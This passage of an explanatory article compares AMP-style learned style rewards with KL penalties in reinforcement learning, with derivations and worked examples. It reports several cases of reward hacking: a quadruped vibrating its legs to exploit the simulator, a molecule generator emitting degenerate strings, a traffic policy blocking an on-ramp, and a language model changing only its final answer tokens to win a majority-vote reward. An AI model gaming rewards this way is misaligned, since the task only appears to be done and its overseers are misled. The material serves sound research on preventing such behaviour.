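# Learned style rewards as regularizers, and how they compare with KL penalties toward a reference policy

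## What are a style reward and a KL penalty, and what problem do they share?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Engineers use it to teach simulated characters and robots to move, and to adjust language models that have already learned to predict text. In both fields, the reward usually measures little beyond success at the task. A robot earns it by moving at the commanded speed, and a language model earns it by producing text that a scoring program rates highly. Because the reward leaves open how the task should be done, the program often learns a bad way of doing it. For example, the robot reaches the right speed by rattling its feet against the floor, and the language model strings together cheerful words without grammar.

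Both fields respond by adding a second term to the reward. In animation and robotics this is a *style reward*, which is higher when the motion resembles recorded examples of natural motion. Language-model training uses a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) The two terms have nearly the same form, since each is a weighted measure of closeness to some reference, but they measure closeness in quite different ways.

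### What goes wrong with a task reward alone

A *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a walking robot the state includes joint angles and velocities, and an action sets target positions for the joints. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Running the policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay:

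r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The *task reward* is the part of the reward that measures success at the task. If it is the only part, the optimizer can make anything it doesn't measure worse in order to raise the return.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, measured that trade-off on a simulated four-legged robot. Their task reward is higher when the robot more closely matches a commanded velocity and turning rate. They trained one policy on this reward alone, one with 13 additional hand-designed terms to discourage ugly behavior, and one with a style reward learned from recordings of a dog. For each policy, they recorded the speed reached and the cost of transport, a dimensionless measure of energy spent per unit of weight and distance.

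| Reward in training | Speed reached at commands of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at the same commands |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.42, 0.82, 1.22, 1.61 | 14.03, 8.00, 6.05, 5.18 |
| Task reward and hand-designed terms | 0.41, 0.88, 1.28, 1.67 | 1.54, 1.37, 1.40, 1.41 |
| Task reward and learned style reward | 0.36, 0.77, 1.11, 1.52 | 1.07, 0.93, 1.02, 1.12 |

The task-only policy comes closest to the requested speed at three of the four commands. It does this by vibrating the legs with large torques, which relies on inaccuracies in the simulator's physics and which the task reward does not penalize. The experimenters judged the motion too violent to try on the real robot.

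Language models fail in a similar way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages from novels, rewarding text that a classifier rated as positive. With no penalty for drifting from the original model, two continuations of the same passage both opened with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" An earlier experiment with melodies measured the drift. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a network that had learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs and trained it further on rules of music theory alone. By the end, the original network assigned the new model's choices an average log-probability of −3.65. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.026 per choice, close to the chance of picking any given action at random from the 38 available.

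Hand-designed terms can repair such behavior, as the middle row of the table shows, but someone has to think of each term and tune its weight, often again for every new robot or skill. A learned style reward and a KL penalty both replace these terms with a reference.

### Learning a reward from examples

The style reward grew out of imitation learning, where a policy has examples to copy and no task reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

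d(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. Expected return is the sum of rewards over all states and actions, weighted by the occupancy measure d. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so copying an expert amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure.

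Matching the recordings exactly is impractical because they are finite and, in a large environment, miss almost every state. A policy that matched them exactly would have to avoid every situation they happen not to contain. Ho and Ermon instead used a softer comparison from generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images. A second network, the *discriminator*, receives a state and an action and estimates whether the pair came from the expert or from the policy. This estimate serves as the policy's reward, so training makes the policy act more like the expert.

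Their algorithm repeatedly runs the policy, takes one gradient step to improve the discriminator on the fresh behavior, and takes one policy step against the updated discriminator. In their version, the discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1 and is high for the policy's behavior, so the policy minimizes log D. They showed that the best achievable discriminator loss equals, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures. A policy that no discriminator can tell from the expert has therefore matched the expert's occupancy measure.

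On a simulated three-dimensional humanoid, the method matched the expert's performance at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never got above 60 percent of that level. But the experts in these experiments were other trained policies running in the same body and simulator, with every action recorded. Recordings of a human or a dog come from a different body and don't include the actions.

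### AMP, step by step

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, adapted the discriminator to recorded motion and turned its score from the whole objective into one of two terms. The name stands for Adversarial Motion Priors. At each step the policy receives

r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style

The task reward covers what a simulated character should do, such as reach a location or punch a target, and the style reward covers how it moves while doing so. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for every task. Escontrela and colleagues, who applied the method to a real robot, used 0.35 for the task and 0.65 for style. The *reference data* are unlabeled motion clips, with no indication of which clip suits which moment. The largest dataset in the animation work held 56 clips totaling 434 seconds, while the robot dog's dataset was 4.5 seconds of motion data from a German Shepherd.

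A motion clip records poses but not motor commands, and a human actor's muscles have no counterpart in a character's joint controllers anyway, so a discriminator that compares actions can't use the clips. AMP's discriminator instead takes features of a *state transition*, a pair of consecutive states (s, s′). These features are the velocity and rotation rate of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. Peng and colleagues left out task information so that the score depends only on the motion and one set of clips can serve many tasks.

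They also changed the loss. A discriminator with an output squeezed between 0 and 1 flattens out once it becomes confident, and the policy then gets almost no gradient to follow. AMP uses least-squares regression. The discriminator learns to predict +1 for transitions from the reference data and −1 for transitions from the policy, a loss that Peng and colleagues link to yet another measure of distance, the Pearson χ² divergence. The output D can now be any real number, and a formula turns it into a reward between 0 and 1:

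r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

A transition that scores +1, like typical reference data, earns the full reward of 1, and one that scores −1 earns 0. Because the formula is quadratic, a score of 0, which favors neither source, still earns 0.75. A perfect imitator would earn 0.75 per step rather than 1, because its transitions are equally likely to come from either source and the best least-squares prediction for them is 0, halfway between the targets. Scores above +1 lower the reward again, and it reaches 0 at +3.

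A third term in the discriminator's loss keeps training stable. The complete loss is

E_data (D − 1)² + E_policy (D + 1)² + (w_gp / 2) · E_data ‖∇D‖²

where E_data and E_policy are averages over the reference data and the policy's transitions, and ∇D is the gradient of the score with respect to the input features. This last part is the *gradient penalty*, with a weight w_gp of 10. If the score still slopes at a point where real data lie, the policy can gain by moving past the data in the direction of the slope, and the two networks start to chase each other. The penalty flattens the score around the reference samples. When Peng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, this proved the most important: without it, performance swung widely during training and the finished motions had visible flaws.

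One round of training then runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of trajectories with their task rewards.
2. Score every transition with the current discriminator, convert the score to a style reward, and record the weighted sum of both rewards.
3. Store the trajectories in a *replay buffer*, which also holds behavior from earlier rounds.
4. Update the discriminator several times, each time on equal batches from the reference data and from the buffer.
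5. Update the policy, and the value function that predicts its return, on the rewards recorded in step 2.

The buffer keeps the discriminator from fitting only the latest batch and forgetting the policy's earlier behavior. In each round, the policy learns from scores the discriminator gave *before* its update, whereas Ho and Ermon updated the discriminator first. In either order, the discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes, which makes it a *co-trained discriminator*. Training with a *frozen discriminator*, whose weights stay fixed, would skip step 4.

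Methods called AMP today don't all use these exact formulas. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the least-squares targets and the 2021 reward. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains the discriminator as an ordinary classifier and rewards the policy with −log(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that a motion came from the data. That reward has no upper bound, so a motion that the discriminator rates as almost certainly real can receive a far larger reward than one it rates as probably real. A result about "AMP" may therefore depend on which reward the experimenters used.

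### The KL penalty

Language-model training has an advantage that motion work lacks. The model before reinforcement learning is itself a policy, and it gives an explicit probability to every possible next token. A copy with fixed weights can serve as the *reference policy*, and comparing the new policy with it takes no discriminator. With x for the prompt and y for the response, Ziegler and colleagues maximize

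E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here is the average, over responses that π itself produces, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). In practice they subtract that difference from the reward of each sampled response:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.05. The log-ratio is about 2.3, and multiplying it by β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for summarizing news articles, gives a penalty of 0.23 for that token. They had scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs, so the penalty for this one token is about a quarter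 of a standard deviation. If the policy samples a token that it makes less likely than the reference does, the penalty for that token is negative and slightly raises the reward, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples is never negative.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward. A large β keeps these factors nearly equal, so the policy stays close to the reference. When β is small, the reward mostly determines the policy, but a response the reference gives zero probability still has zero probability, however high its reward.

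Choosing β in advance is awkward because runs with the same β can end at quite different distances from the reference. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target distance and adjusted β during training to reach it, changing β by at most 2 percent per update. Their target for positive continuations was 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) over 24 generated tokens. A model at that distance can still differ considerably from the reference, typically giving its own continuations about 22,000 times the probability that the reference gives them.

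The KL penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to pretrained sequence models in a paper first posted in 2016 and published in 2017, testing it on melodies and molecules. They also tried a simpler version that just adds the reference model's log-probability to the reward, but the optimal policy under that version always makes the single best-scoring choice. The full KL divergence also includes the policy's own log-probability, which acts as a reward for variety and keeps the output random. Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of texts, and it became a core technique for fine-tuning language models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is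 now most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

Robotics papers also report KL values, which can mislead readers used to KL penalties in language models. Escontrela and colleagues tuned their learning rate to hold a KL divergence of 0.01, but that limits how far one update moves the policy from its previous version, not how far the policy can move from a fixed reference policy.

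Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for their penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's judgments are valid. For the story continuations it was also part of the task itself: labelers judged only whether a text was happy or vivid, and the KL term had to supply coherence. This last purpose is very close to what a style reward does for a walking robot. (The vocabulary is unhelpful here, since Ziegler and colleagues call the labelers' criterion "style", and in their setup that is the task reward.)

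A programming accident in the same project shows that a KL penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward pushes its content in the wrong direction. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign in the KL term, so the penalty still pulled the model toward natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text the lowest ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

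### Regularizer or target

A *regularizer* is a term added to an objective to keep the solution near a reference, not because the term is a goal in itself. The KL penalty fits this definition, and Ziegler and colleagues use the term "KL regularization". Robotics researchers now describe AMP in the same way. Zhang and colleagues train a humanoid to evade thrown objects in *Humanoid Dodgeball*, and they list the AMP reward under "Regularization rewards", next to penalties on joint acceleration and foot slip. Its weight is 10, compared with 40 to 60 for the three dodging rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a coefficient that balances "AMP regularization" against the task in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*. They switch AMP off for running and jumping because they expect it to restrict those motions.

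Their coefficient β multiplies the task reward, so a higher β means *less* regularization, whereas in a KL penalty it means more. In *DAMP* (2026), another method for humanoid walking, β is the weight on the style reward. The letter is easy to misread because the formulas are similar across the two fields.

AMP's users want it to act as a regularizer, but the training procedure does not guarantee that it will. The policy may instead engage in *exploitation*, or reward hacking, which means raising a learned or proxy reward without the improvement that the reward was designed to measure. The vibrating quadruped exploited its simulator. Jaques and colleagues saw a model exploit a hand-written reward when they scored generated molecules for drug-like properties. The model learned to repeat the one-letter molecule "N" or write an unrealistically long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers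 had to add penalties against both.

A KL penalty doesn't rule out this kind of exploitation of the task reward, and how well it limits the damage has to be tested by experiment. The penalty itself is harder to exploit because it is a fixed function of two sets of known probabilities, so a policy can reduce its expected value only by moving closer to the reference. The style reward is the output of a neural network trained on a limited number of clips, and the policy is trained directly to produce whatever that network scores highly. The policy can raise its score by moving more like the reference data, but also by finding motions that the network scores too highly. The question is therefore when the style term works as a regularizer and when it becomes another reward for the policy to exploit.

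## Is a style reward mathematically a penalty for leaving the data?

With an ideal discriminator, a style reward is a penalty for leaving the data. One common form makes the training objective the task reward minus the KL divergence between the policy's motions and those in the data. AMP uses another formula, which gives a different penalty. The two penalties are nearly equal while the policy stays close to the data, but AMP's has a maximum that it can't exceed however strange the motion gets, so a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

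### From a classifier to a KL divergence

Let x stand for one sample of motion as the discriminator receives it. In AMP, x is a pair of consecutive states. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps AMP's reward formula but uses five-step sequences. Let p(x) be the probability of x in the reference data and q(x) its probability under the policy, which is the policy's occupancy measure rescaled to add up to 1. The *density ratio* is

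u(x) = q(x) / p(x)

A motion with u = 3 occurs three times as often in the policy's behavior as in the data, and u is infinite for a motion that never occurs in the data.

Suppose the discriminator is an ordinary classifier that receives equal numbers of samples from both sources. Its output D estimates the probability that x came from the data, so here a high D means "looks like data", the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. The best possible estimate is

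D = p / (p + q) = 1 / (1 + u)

and its log-odds are

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p / q) = −log u

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an imitation method from 2018, uses these log-odds as the policy's reward. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, worked out what that reward optimizes. The policy's return is, up to a constant factor, the average reward over the samples it produces, and the average of −log u over those samples is −KL(q ‖ p). Adding a task reward and a weight w on the style term gives

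E_q[ r_task ] + w · E_q[ −log u ] = E_q[ r_task ] − w · KL(q ‖ p)

The right-hand side has the same form as the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used for language models, with w in place of β. The direction of the divergence is also the same, since both average over the trained policy's own samples. But the language-model penalty compares probabilities of actions, while this one compares how often each motion occurs. This penalty also needs a discriminator to estimate the ratio, because the motion clips are only samples from p.

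In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start instead from a penalty on the divergence between two occupancy measures. They can't compute this divergence in closed form, so they train a discriminator to estimate it.

### Why the policy can treat the discriminator as fixed

This argument appears to have a gap, because training seems to leave out half of the gradient. The ratio u depends on the policy, so changing the policy also changes the reward. Yet the training procedure scores a batch of motion, holds those scores fixed, and updates the policy as if the scores came from the environment.

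For the KL divergence, the missing half is zero. Let δq(x) be a small change in the policy's distribution. By the product rule, the divergence Σ q log(q/p) changes by

Σ δq · log(q/p) + Σ q · (δq / q)

The second sum is Σ δq, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. The remaining term is the change in the average of log u with log u held fixed. *Probability Functional Descent* (Chu, Blanchet and Glynn, 2019) proved a general version of this chain rule, in which the discriminator estimates the derivative. The result holds only at the current policy. After a step, u has changed, and the discriminator must be updated before the next gradient is exact again.

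The same argument covers a whole family of distances, the *f-divergences*. Each comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f = Σ p · f(u)

A small change δq in the policy q changes the divergence by Σ δq · f′(u), where u = q/p and f′ is the slope of f. A policy that receives −f′(u) as a fixed reward therefore takes exact gradient steps down the divergence. When f(u) = u log u, the divergence is KL(q ‖ p) and the reward is −log u − 1, which is the log-odds reward minus a constant.

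*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) and work by Ghasemipour and colleagues build imitation methods on this family. Both define f on the ratio of data to policy, v = 1/u, so the policy reward takes the less compact form v·f′(v) − f(v). Rewriting this reward in terms of u gives the −f′(u) rule.

The rule also works backwards. If a style reward falls as u rises, integrating it recovers f and so identifies the divergence the policy is descending. The discriminator's training loss matters only because it determines how to compute u from its output. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, made this point for image generators and tested it on a small problem, fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of two. They kept the discriminator's loss fixed and changed only the loss of the generator,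 the counterpart of the policy here. Each run approximately minimized the divergence corresponding to the generator's loss.

Applied to four rewards in use, the rule gives the following.

| Reward | In terms of u | Divergence it reduces | At a perfect match (u = 1) | Outside the data (u → ∞) | Where the policy almost never goes (u → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | −log u | KL(q ‖ p) | 0 | −∞ | +∞ |
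| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + 1/u) | Jensen-Shannon | 0.69 | 0 | +∞ |
| log D | −log(1 + u) | KL(½p + ½q ‖ p) | −0.69 | −∞ | 0 |
| AMP (2021) | 1 − (u/(1+u))² | derived below | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle rows are easy to confuse. Ho and Ermon's reward, translated to the convention used here, is −log(1 − D). Ghasemipour and colleagues write the same method's reward as log D but still associate it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. According to Shannon and colleagues, log D reduces a different divergence, which they call softened reverse KL. The distinction matters when a policy leaves the data, because of the two rewards, only log D penalizes that without limit.

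### The divergence inside AMP

The AMP row is a derivation from the general rule, not a published result. At a given x, the best output of AMP's least-squares discriminator is the average of its two targets, +1 for data and −1 for the policy, weighted by how often each source produces x. Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the general formula, and with AMP's targets it becomes

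D = (p − q) / (p + q) = (1 − u) / (1 + u)

This output never leaves the range from −1 to +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −2u/(1 + u), and substituting that into AMP's reward, max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²), gives

r_style = 1 − ( u / (1 + u) )²

A perfect imitator has u = 1 and receives a reward of 0.75. The reward approaches 1 for recorded motions that the policy hardly ever performs and is 0 for motions outside the data. The expression is never negative, so clipping it at zero has no effect.

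The reward falls steadily as u rises, so it corresponds to a valid f-divergence. By the rule, f′(u) must equal (u/(1+u))² minus a constant. Choosing the constant so that f′(1) = 0 and integrating gives

f(u) = ¾u − 2 log((1 + u)/2) − 1/(1 + u) − ¼

Written with the two distributions and their midpoint m = (p + q)/2, the divergence is

D_AMP = 2 · KL(p ‖ m) − ¼ · Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

The style penalty is zero when the policy matches the data and reaches its maximum of 2 log 2 − ½ (about 0.89) when the two have no motion in common, whereas KL(q ‖ p) has no upper bound.

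Close to the data the difference nearly disappears. Shannon and colleagues note that all f-divergences behave like a scaled KL divergence when the two distributions are similar, with the scale set by the curvature of f at u = 1. For AMP that curvature is ¼. For small departures, then, AMP acts like a KL penalty with

β ≈ ¼ · w_style / w_task

Peng and colleagues weighted the task and style rewards equally, which corresponds to a β of 0.25. Escontrela and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for the task and 0.65 for style, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46.

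If the discriminator is optimal, the *average* style reward over the policy's behavior can't exceed 0.75, however the policy behaves. A persistently higher average in a training log therefore means that the discriminator is not optimal.

However, that average does not directly measure D_AMP. A reward can have the right value under the optimal discriminator and still have the gradient of a different divergence. Shannon and colleagues found this mismatch in Poole and colleagues' earlier analysis of image generators, which identified the wrong divergence because it matched the values.

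### The Pearson chi-squared claim

Peng and colleagues claim that AMP minimizes the Pearson χ² divergence between data and policy, but the result they cite, from Mao and colleagues, doesn't cover AMP's reward.

Mao and colleagues use three target values: a for generated samples, b for real ones, and c for the score the generator is trained to obtain. Their divergence proof requires b − a = 2 and b − c = 1. AMP has a = −1 and b = 1, which meets the first condition, but its reward peaks at a score of 1, so c = 1 and b − c = 0. Mao and colleagues also recommend setting c = b and saw similar image quality, but they prove no divergence result for that case.

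Even where the proof applies, the divergence is a Pearson χ² between p + q and 2q, not the usual one between data and policy. It simplifies to Σ (p − q)²/(p + q), which can't exceed 2. The usual version, depending on its direction, penalizes without limit either motions outside the data or recorded motions that the policy never performs. AMP does neither, so a reader who relied on the χ² label would expect a much stricter penalty than AMP applies.

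The proof also has the value-versus-gradient problem, because it evaluates the generator's loss after the discriminator has fully adapted, while training holds the discriminator fixed during each step. With c = 0, a policy's reward would be −D², which is highest at u = 1 and lower on both sides, so it would discourage recorded motions that the policy performs too rarely. Under the fixed-discriminator rule, the reward that descends Σ (p − q)²/(p + q) is (D + 1)².

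### Walking, running and hopping

A one-step choice shows how the two penalties differ. A character chooses once between walking and running, and the reference data is 90 percent walking and 10 percent running. With only one decision, comparing actions is the same as comparing visited motions, so AMP and a KL penalty apply to the same problem. The AMP weights are 0.5 each, and the discriminator is optimal.

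If the task favors neither gait, the policy copies the data's 90–10 split and both gaits earn a style reward of 0.75. Now suppose running earns 0.3 more task reward than walking. The policy runs more often, which raises u for running and lowers its style reward until it is 0.3 below walking's, which cancels the task advantage. This happens at about 25 percent running, where u is 2.5 for running and 0.83 for walking, and the style rewards are 0.49 and 0.79.

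With a bonus of 1, no such balance exists. If the policy always runs, u for running is 10 and running earns a style reward of 0.17, while walking would earn the maximum of 1. This gap of 0.83 is the largest the style reward can produce between the two gaits, and it is smaller than the bonus, so the policy always runs.

For the best policy under a KL penalty, the odds of running are

(0.1 / 0.9) · exp(bonus / β)

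A β of about 0.27 gives the same 25 percent share of running at a bonus of 0.3. With the same β, a bonus of 1 raises the share to about 81 percent, and larger bonuses bring it closer to 100 percent without reaching it.

The difference is greater for a behavior that the data don't contain, such as hopping. Under a KL penalty, the probability of hopping is zero at any bonus. Under AMP, hopping earns no style reward, while the recorded gaits earn 0.75 each as long as the policy matches the data. The policy therefore starts to hop once the bonus for hopping exceeds 0.75. As it hops more, it performs the recorded gaits less, and their style reward rises toward 1, so hopping increases gradually with the bonus. The policy hops 19 percent of the time at a bonus of 0.8, 54 percent at 0.9, and 100 percent at 1.

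With other weights, these thresholds scale by w_style/w_task. With a task weight of 0.35 and a style weight of 0.65, hopping appears above a bonus of about 1.4 and takes over at about 1.9. A heavier style weight raises the ceiling on the style penalty but does not remove it.

Because AMP's discriminator doesn't see the task, u compares overall frequencies across all commands. In the same example, suppose the training commands call for running half the time, and the character runs exactly like the recorded actor. Running then has u = 5 and a style reward of only 0.31, against 0.87 for walking. The style reward therefore also penalizes a mix of gaits that differs from the dataset's, even when every stride is natural.

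### A capped price for unnatural behavior

The table shows how large a bonus a behavior needs to make up half of what the policy does, depending on how rare the behavior is. All rows use equal AMP weights and the same KL penalty as above.

| Behavior's share of the reference data | Bonus needed under AMP | Bonus needed under the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1 percent | 0.85 | 1.25 |
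| 1 in a million | 0.89 | 3.77 |
| Absent | 0.89 | No bonus is enough |

For a fairly common behavior the two penalties are almost interchangeable. For rarer ones the KL price keeps rising, by about 0.63 for every tenfold drop in the reference probability, while AMP's price levels off. AMP therefore caps the price of unnatural behavior, and a KL penalty doesn't. (The χ² occupancy penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues favor is steeper still for behavior far outside the reference, since it grows with u itself instead of its logarithm.)

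Ke and colleagues saw the unbounded penalty as an advantage when they chose KL(q ‖ p) for imitation. In their example, a driver sometimes steers left around a tree and sometimes right. A learner that can only produce a single bell curve of steering angles has to settle on one side or aim between them, at the tree. Under KL(q ‖ p), the penalty for ignoring one of the two routes is small, but the penalty for trajectories that the demonstrations make improbable can grow without limit, so the learner picks a side. AMP's divergence also gives only a small penalty for ignoring a route, but its penalty for improbable trajectories is bounded, so a task reward for going straight ahead could outweigh it and lead the learner to hit the tree.

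The cap also means that an ideal AMP discriminator gives the same reward to every motion outside the data. A slight limp that no clip contains and a violent rattling of the legs both get exactly 0. In a longer task the cap applies at every step, so a policy that moves bizarrely for ten steps loses at most ten steps' worth of style reward. It can make up for that loss if those steps lead to a higher task reward over the next few hundred.

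AMP's cap depends on the reward having both a floor and a maximum. Mo and colleagues use −log(1 − D), which also falls to 0 outside the data but has no upper limit. With equal weights, hopping would start to appear at a bonus of 0.69, slightly lower than under the 2021 formula. It would never fully replace the recorded gaits, because a recorded gait's reward keeps rising as the policy uses it less. The policy would still use the recorded gaits 58 percent of the time at a bonus of 1, and about 5 percent at a bonus of 3.

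An uncapped KL penalty doesn't guarantee good behavior either, because it discourages outputs that are rare under the reference policy but does little to discourage bad outputs that are already common under it.

### What the derivation assumes

All of these numbers depend on the discriminator being optimal. A real one gets only a few updates per round, and AMP's gradient penalty flattens its score around the data. Its output therefore only approximates (1 − u)/(1 + u), and the policy can exploit the error wherever the discriminator scores a motion too highly. Shannon and colleagues call this kind of training approximate divergence minimization because the discriminator is not optimal.

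*Full support* means that the policy and the data can produce the same motions, so that u is a meaningful finite number. Strictly, this condition fails in character animation. Peng and colleagues point out that transitions recorded from a human actor may be physically impossible for the simulated character. The clips are also a finite set of points, and a policy that picks from a continuous range of joint targets will practically never reproduce one exactly. An optimal discriminator could memorize the clips and give everything the character does a reward of 0, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Style rewards work in practice because the discriminator generalizes and gives partial credit to motions near the data. The distribution p in the formulas is therefore best understood as a smoothed version of the clips, where the network, its input features and the gradient penalty determine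 the smoothing.

The derivation also requires *fresh samples*, meaning that the discriminator learns from the current policy's behavior, but AMP's replay buffer mixes in older behavior. Suppose the policy has just gone from 10 to 25 percent running while the buffer still averages 15 percent. The discriminator then estimates u = 1.5 for running instead of 2.5 and gives a style reward of 0.64 instead of 0.49. Because the penalty lags behind the policy, the policy can overshoot the balance point.

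Constants in the reward can be ignored only if the policy can't change how long an episode lasts. Ghasemipour and colleagues' proof covers episodes of equal length, or ones that end with a fixed probability at each step. However, Peng and colleagues end most episodes as soon as any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground. AMP's style reward is never negative, so staying upright longer can only add to the return. This gives the policy an incentive to avoid falling that is unrelated to resembling the data. The log-odds reward is negative wherever u is above 1, so a policy that imitates badly can get a higher return by falling early.

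## How does matching visited states differ from matching actions?

A KL penalty compares actions in the same state, while a discriminator compares how often states or motions occur. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated diabetes patient to show how much the results can differ. A controller gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its actions are almost the same, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

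The two penalties also apply for different lengths of time. Suppose a humanoid drops to its knees with one unusual movement and then crawls exactly as the reference policy would from that position. The KL penalty applies only to the drop. If the reference data contain only walking, a style reward stays low throughout the crawl.

### How small differences in actions add up

The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. When two policies act in the same environment, the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the KL divergence between their trajectories is the sum of the action divergences at each step. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses this decomposition to analyze imitation. Looking at only one step of a trajectory discards information, which can only lower the divergence, and so can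 averaging over steps. This gives an upper bound on the divergence between occupancy measures:

KL(d_π ‖ d_ref) ≤ k₀ + γk₁ + γ²k₂ + …

Here d_π and d_ref are the two occupancy measures, rescaled to add up to 1, and kₜ is the expected KL divergence between the action distributions at step t. If every kₜ is 0.01 and the discount γ is 0.99, the discounted sum of the kₜ is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.

The divergence over states and actions (the occupancy divergence) equals the divergence over states alone plus the average action divergence, so in this example it is also at least 0.01. The same action penalty can therefore accompany an occupancy divergence anywhere from 0.01 to 1. At the low end, the differences in actions have no lasting effect, while at the high end they all push the policy toward the same unfamiliar states.

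Research on imitation learning had already found this dependence on the horizon. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that when a policy copies an expert's actions, the possible loss in return grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that differences in actions change which states the policy visits, which in turn changes the return. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives bounds for both kinds of matching. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The bounds then allow a loss of up to 71 for an average action KL of 0.0001, and up to 1.4 for a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0001 between occupancy measures. These are worst cases for two different measures of distance, so the numbers mainly show how fast each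 bound grows with the horizon.

### Why the difference disappears for a single response

Language-model training usually treats a prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. The policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so the prompt's probability cancels in the density ratio of a prompt-response pair, leaving π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Matching actions and matching occupancy measures are therefore equivalent in this setting, as Laidlaw and colleagues prove for every f-divergence.

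They also prove it for the KL divergence when each token counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Each state therefore determines all the earlier steps, so the upper bound above becomes an equality. This covers the usual implementation. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that implementation gives the reward model's score at the end of the response and applies the KL penalty at each token.

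Both penalties may be ineffective. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines training without correct answers, where a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. The per-token penalty accumulates over every token that changes, but the reward depends only on the final answer. The paper argues that the model can therefore earn the reward with the least penalty by leaving its reasoning alone and changing only the few tokens of the answer. Because the two penalties are equal, an occupancy penalty would have the same weakness here.

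### When is a proxy reward good enough to optimize?

Laidlaw and colleagues base their argument for occupancy penalties on a definition of reward hacking. A designer has a true reward in mind and writes down, or learns, a *proxy reward* that tracks it under ordinary behavior. In their traffic simulator, the true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a policy trained on the proxy parks an autonomous car on the highway's on-ramp, so highway traffic moves quickly while the cars behind the parked one wait forever.

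They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions of a reference policy (which they call the base policy). The definition does not restrict the proxy in states that the reference policy never visits. It also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

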